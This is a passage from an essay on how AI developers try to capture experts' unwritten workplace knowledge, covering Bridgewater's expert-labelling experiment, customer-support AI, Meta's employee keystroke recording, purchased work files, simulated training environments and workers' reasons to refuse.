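A simulated year also passes without a new technology or a change in the law unless the designers include one, and the real shops have been open for only months. Andon Market's lease is long enough for observers to see how an agent handles some decisions that take a long time to show results, such as whether to change what the shop sells. But the same model would have to stay in charge, and Project Vend went through three models in 2025 alone.

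## Whether unwritten knowledge can be captured from people at work

Some of the agents that ran shops did better after someone who had watched them fail wrote down the check they were missing. A company can also collect such knowledge before anything fails by interviewing its experts, asking them to judge examples, recording them at work, or paying them to build exercises for a model to practise on. AI developers can also buy finished work and old files from other companies. These methods capture different kinds of knowledge, and most need people who are willing to share what they know.

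### What experts leave out when they explain

The builders of expert systems relied on interviews, with poor results. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) measured how much experienced surgeons leave out when they teach. They filmed three surgeons explaining an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck, then compared each explanation with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They did so unintentionally, because someone who has done an operation many times no longer notices every choice.

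When interviewers took surgeons through the operation and prompted them, the share of steps they described rose from 44 to 66 per cent. Asking several surgeons should help further. Three who each left out 34 per cent of the steps would together miss only about 4 per cent (0.34³) if their omissions were independent, but they would probably miss more, because what has become automatic for one surgeon is likely to be automatic for the others. A step that every surgeon forgot would also be missing from the study's list of 46 steps, so the study may understate how much surgeons leave out.

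Interviews also cannot recover what the experts never knew. An essay about tacit knowledge on the website Nintil describes Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. When manufacturers tried to make it again decades later, they had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but the work still took years and cost millions of dollars. An impurity was essential, and nobody on the original team had known about it.

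Collins, whom the essay quotes, suggested that scientists could at least report how hard an experiment was. In his sample entry, a team needs 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, but only about seven runs for each new sample after that. Such reports would help an AI agent, which otherwise cannot tell whether ten failures mean the recipe is wrong or that it should keep trying.

### Bridgewater's experiment

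Experts can make judgements they can't explain, so a company can collect the judgements instead of explanations. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes how the investment firm did this for six routine tasks, such as deciding which news articles its investors should read. In one example, the investors dismissed a mention of Greenland because of the rest of the article, but thought tariffs on China were highly relevant to American markets. Both involve geopolitics and finance, so a crude rule based on topic would not separate them.

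Bridgewater measured how often models gave the same answers as its investors.

| Model and instructions | Accuracy | Mistakes per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| General models, simple instructions | about 50% | about 50 |
| General models, instructions written by experts | about 75% | about 25 |
| Best general model with the best instructions | 78.2% | 21.8 |
| Smaller model trained on experts' judgements | 84.7% | 15.3 |

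By Bridgewater's own account, better prompts removed about half of the mistakes, and only automatic methods of improving the prompts added nothing. The experts had suggested, for instance, that models should separate relevant and interesting articles from relevant but dull ones. A small company's stock-market debut is financial news, but it matters little to a firm that invests according to the state of whole economies. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, nevertheless writes that better prompts "didn't work", and cites the experiment in support of Polanyi.

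So when the investors had to write instructions, they could state much of what the models had lacked. The remaining 6.5-point gap is better evidence of judgement they could not put into words, though further interviews might have narrowed it too.

Good training examples were also hard to get. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on these labels did badly because many were wrong. Having its investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so it found a cheaper method.

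1. It trained a model on the non-experts' labels.
2. It had the model label the same documents again.
3. Where the model and the original label disagreed, it sent the document to an expert.
4. It trained on the corrected labels and tested the result on separate documents.

If the model disagreed with a fifth of 10,000 labels, experts would have to read 2,000 documents instead of all 10,000. But a model can learn a mistake that the non-experts made consistently. It would then agree with their labels, and no expert would see those documents.

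For the final training, Bridgewater used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B, an open model. A standard method improved accuracy a lot but left it below the 80 per cent that the investors wanted. Several changes then raised it above that level, including alternating between batches from different tasks instead of mixing the tasks in each batch. A firm with equally good labels but less skill at training might therefore have missed the target. The general models cost nearly 14 times as much to run as the trained model.

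These figures come from an internal evaluation, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. Bridgewater published it with Thinking Machines Lab, which supplied the training service and has an interest in selling it. The account does not report how often two investors would agree with each other, so it is hard to say how far above 84.7 per cent a model could score. Accuracy here also means agreement with the investors, who may overlook an article that would have made the firm money.

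### Learning from customer-support conversations

Some jobs produce labelled examples as a by-product of the work. In customer support, software keeps the customer's question, the worker's reply and often a record of whether the reply solved the problem. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, with data on how these had turned out and which workers were the best.

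Workers with the tool solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers solved about 30 per cent more, while the best workers became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Newcomers with the tool and two months' experience did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool.

The most likely explanation is that the model passed on the best workers' habits without anyone having to write them down, since weaker workers' messages became more like those of stronger ones. Workers who had used the tool also kept some of their improvement during outages, so they had apparently learned from it. But the tool directed workers to technical documents too, so some of the gain came from explicit knowledge. The study also doesn't show whether the model could have handled customers by itself.

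### Recording staff at their computers

Few office jobs leave such a complete record. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would install software to log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). It wanted to train agents to use computers as people do. In an internal announcement, Meta said that models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts (quoted in Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

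A log of clicks suits that purpose because it captures small habits that people rarely describe, but it is a poor way to learn judgement. Suppose a purchasing manager opens two quotations and orders from the more expensive supplier. The log doesn't show that the cheaper supplier delivered late last spring, or that she considered and rejected a third before she touched the keyboard. A model trained on her logs could learn to prefer higher prices.

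A record of someone's computer work shows more than the finished product. A document's history includes deleted paragraphs, and a browser's history includes offers the user viewed and turned down. But the record includes a rejected alternative only if it reached the screen, and experienced people reject many ideas too quickly for them to get there.

Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, argues that a useful trace must record work in enough detail to preserve its meaning, but not so much that keystrokes obscure it. It must also let someone infer the intention behind an action. She doubts that asking experts afterwards reveals that intention, because their explanations are incomplete reconstructions. A company could capture more of the reason by asking a brief question at the moment of an important decision, but nobody would tolerate such interruptions all day.

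### Finished work and the files of closed companies

AI developers can also buy work that people have already done. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that in early 2026 OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from current or past jobs. Contractors supply the original request along with the finished work. Abdullahi presents this as a way to test models, but Outlook Business's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says that OpenAI would also use the files for training.

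The request makes these files more useful than a presentation found online, because it shows the model what the client wanted. The steps between the request and the finished file are still missing. For example, a contractor who submits a budget doesn't include the two versions her manager rejected unless somebody asks for them.

An archive of a company's messages may contain those versions and the argument about them. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, has launched a service that lets them sell their code, emails and Slack messages. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders. That is about $10,000 a deal, which is very little for what may be years of a company's correspondence.

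Futurism raises the question of whether a model can learn well from a company that went out of business. It probably can if it can also compare that company with ones that survived. Most business books leave out failures, as chemistry journals do, but an archive made up only of failures would be misleading in the opposite way. Successful companies have much less reason to sell their files.

SimpleClosure also removes personal information before a sale, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. This protects former employees, but if it removes every name without a consistent substitute, a model can no longer learn which managers' promises were reliable. The archive also lacks anything people settled in conversation and never wrote down.

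### Practice tasks built by specialists

Developers use some of this material to build simulated workplaces, where a model can practise by reinforcement learning. One product, Roots, is an imaginary holding company in which agents do financial work and manage complicated calendars. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such environments, according to Gizmodo.

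An example from Oderinwale shows how specialists' experience can get into an exercise. An engineer writes a program to track new apartment listings. It runs without an error but finds nothing, because the website has quietly blocked it for making too many requests. An experienced engineer would suspect this, whereas a model that has only read code may start changing parts of the program that work. To turn the case into a practice task:

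1. A specialist builds an imitation website that blocks frequent visitors without telling them.
2. She writes a test that checks whether new listings reach the program's database.
3. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.
4. She changes details such as the limit on requests, so that the model cannot simply memorise one answer.

She only has to remember that such problems occur and recognise when the program is working; she doesn't have to explain how she would have spotted the problem. Mechanize, a company founded in 2025 to automate software engineering, builds exercises of this kind partly from public examples of real work.

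The specialist can't check work such as a business plan with a simple test, and would have to write down criteria instead. Spangher and colleagues found that the more they emphasised written criteria in a model of people's preferences, the more of the unstated preference the model lost. An exercise, like the vending simulation, also includes only the difficulties its designer thought of.

### Whether training on one job helps with another

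The amount of new data that developers need depends on how far skills carry over from one job to another. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones expects AI to master occupations one by one. Pretraining made models competent at many things at once because text contains information about nearly every field. He argues that practice won't do the same, because the exercises that make a good plumber have little in common with those that make a good actuary. People spend years specialising, and even a very clever person who changes jobs has to learn the new one. He doubts that tacit knowledge would always carry over between town planners in Leeds and Bristol, or between traders at two hedge funds.

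In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize's founders predict that reinforcement learning on thousands of varied exercises will produce models that adapt quickly to new work. They compare this to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on a very wide range of text and could do tasks that earlier models had needed special training for. Mechanize sells such exercises, so it would benefit if developers believed the prediction.

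Training on many tasks has helped language models with new ones before. Jason Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model on more than 60 sets of language tasks and held out whole types of task for testing. The model improved on the held-out types, and improved more as the variety of training tasks grew. But these were short exercises with written instructions, so the model may mainly have learned to follow instructions, which is useful in any job but is a small part of what an experienced employee knows.

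The results described earlier are mixed on whether skills learned in one field transfer to others. Faraday, which learned to replicate machine-learning papers, also did well on papers applying AI to other sciences. But the model that Mule and colleagues trained to predict which method would score higher lost almost all of its advantage in unfamiliar fields. Habits such as designing a small test before an expensive one may carry over well, while knowledge of what usually succeeds in a particular field does not.

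Bridgewater's results fit this division. GPT-5.4 cost 43 per cent more than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate on the firm's tasks. Practice at other jobs would not teach a model which stories interest Bridgewater's investors, and a rival firm might want different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of many organisations. But wider training could reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a firm's preferences, and a few hundred judgements would be far easier to collect than a few hundred thousand. This is consistent with Hugh-Jones's comparison with people, because an experienced trader who moves to a new fund brings useful knowledge from earlier jobs.

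### Ford's veteran engineers

O'Connor gives Ford as a second example of experts training machines. She writes that the company rehired veteran engineers, its "grey beards", to improve its automated quality systems, not to replace them. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that Ford hired 350 such engineers over three years, many of them former employees and the rest from suppliers. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. Ford's executives partly confirm O'Connor's account, saying that the engineers have since reprogrammed the AI tools.

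But training AI seems to be only part of the engineers' job. Ford (2026) puts their number at roughly 300 and says they run weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. It does not mention them training AI. A company representative described their work similarly to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, and the engineers also teach younger colleagues. The executives did not explain what the reprogramming involved. If the engineers added checks for faults they knew about, they were writing down explicit rules, much as people did for expert systems.

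Ford's quality did improve, rising from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of problems in a car's first three months. But Ford had also replaced about two thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing over the past few years, combined departments and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford attributes to better software. It is therefore unclear how much the veterans contributed, and even less clear how much the AI tools they changed did. Ford still recalls more cars than any other manufacturer in America, though its executives expect the number to fall as newer models replace older ones.

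Ford's hiring is better evidence of what a company loses when it lets experts go. Quartz (2026) cites a BBC report that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge. Ford then had to pay to get some of that experience back.

### Why workers may refuse

Experts may not want to hand over what they know. O'Connor compares today's employers with Frederick Winslow Taylor, an engineer who in the early twentieth century sent managers with stopwatches into American factories. Workers had learned their methods by word of mouth or by watching one another, and Taylor wanted managers to record those methods. Managers then told each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated the loss of control, and some went on strike.

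O'Connor thinks employers cannot repeat this with office workers, because training a company's own AI system requires the workers' active cooperation. Bridgewater did need its investors to correct labels, but in customer support a model could learn from conversations workers were already having. The best support workers supplied the most valuable examples and gained the least from the tool. Workers can bargain most effectively where their job leaves no usable record without their help.

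Meta tried to record its employees' work without asking for their consent. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop. That week, the company also confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. By June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the recording, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption.

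Pausing the recording protects privacy but removes some of the most useful examples. A manager is likely to switch it off when she discusses a dismissal or a confidential deal, which is when she uses the most judgement. A worker who fears being replaced also has a reason to record only routine work or to label examples carelessly.

Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June because sensitive data had been visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). The petition eventually had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were worth collecting.

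One worker's refusal achieves little if her colleagues know the same things. Suppose ten buyers at a company can all tell when a supplier is bluffing. The company needs only one or two of them to label examples, so a buyer who holds out alone gains nothing. If all ten held out, they could ask for job guarantees or a share of the savings. O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use this leverage. Shawn Fain, president of the American car workers' union, has called for workers to share in the gains from automation, though he was not speaking specifically about training data.

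### Company secrets and privacy law

Companies have similar reasons to keep their knowledge from AI developers. Bridgewater points out that investors all have the same information, so they can outperform their rivals only through better judgement. It would lose that advantage if its experts' labels helped to train a model that anyone could use. Bridgewater trained a private model instead, but that doesn't improve anyone else's model. Oderinwale expects such private collections to make it hard for customers to change supplier, because what one AI system has learned about their work does not easily transfer to another.

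Contractors may not own the past work they sell. A consultant's report, for example, may belong to her client or former employer. OpenAI gives contractors a tool to remove confidential details, but someone still has to decide which details are confidential, and the person being paid for the file has a reason to be lenient.

The law also affects where developers can collect data. According to Platformer, privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from introducing its recording programme in Europe. IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* explains that European companies need a legal basis for using personal data and must tell people what they collect, whereas American workers have little protection from employer monitoring. Even in the United States, people have brought a class action against the transcription company Otter.ai, alleging that it recorded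 non-users' conversations and trained models on the recordings without consent. If most recordings of office work come from America, models may learn American working habits and do less well in a German or Japanese office, where people have different ways of disagreeing with a manager or closing a deal.
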